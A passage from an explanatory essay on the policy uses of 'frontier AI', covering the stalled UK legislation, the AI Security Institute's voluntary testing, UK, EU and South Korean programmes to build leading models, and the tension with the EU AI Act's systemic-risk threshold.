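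Ministers therefore never had to define "the most powerful AI models" in law. The phrase seems to mean the same as the summit's "frontier AI", but a statute would have had to define it by a compute threshold, a test or a list of companies.

The AI Security Institute has continued without the law. Levi and colleagues consider British testing more institutionalised than the American arrangement, though both are voluntary. If a leading company stopped cooperating, the institute would have no more power to insist than it had in 2023. It publishes many of its methods and some of its results, so outsiders can question them. It usually uses "frontier" in the relative sense. In its July 2026 study of hacking, for example, it measured how many months open models lagged behind the best closed ones.

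### Frontier models as a prize

While the promised law stalled, the British government used the category more readily in its economic policy. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended a new unit for "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". Ministers later gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, five times the AI taskforce's initial funding. The concern here is that Britain may have no frontier company of its own.

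The European Commission had a similar worry. At the Paris summit its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the biggest models. The Commission followed this with a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Entrants propose an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that works in the EU's languages, and the winner gets time on European public supercomputers.

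In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. A model that only just reached that target would not be frontier AI under the British summit definition, which requires a model to match the best, but it may be good enough for a government that wants an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

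The two uses of "frontier" can apply to one model. The model that wins the European competition would have at least 400 billion parameters, so it could cross the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. Its developer would then have to notify the Commission, which had sponsored the model as frontier AI. To avoid the stricter duties, the developer would have to argue that the model was well behind the most advanced ones.
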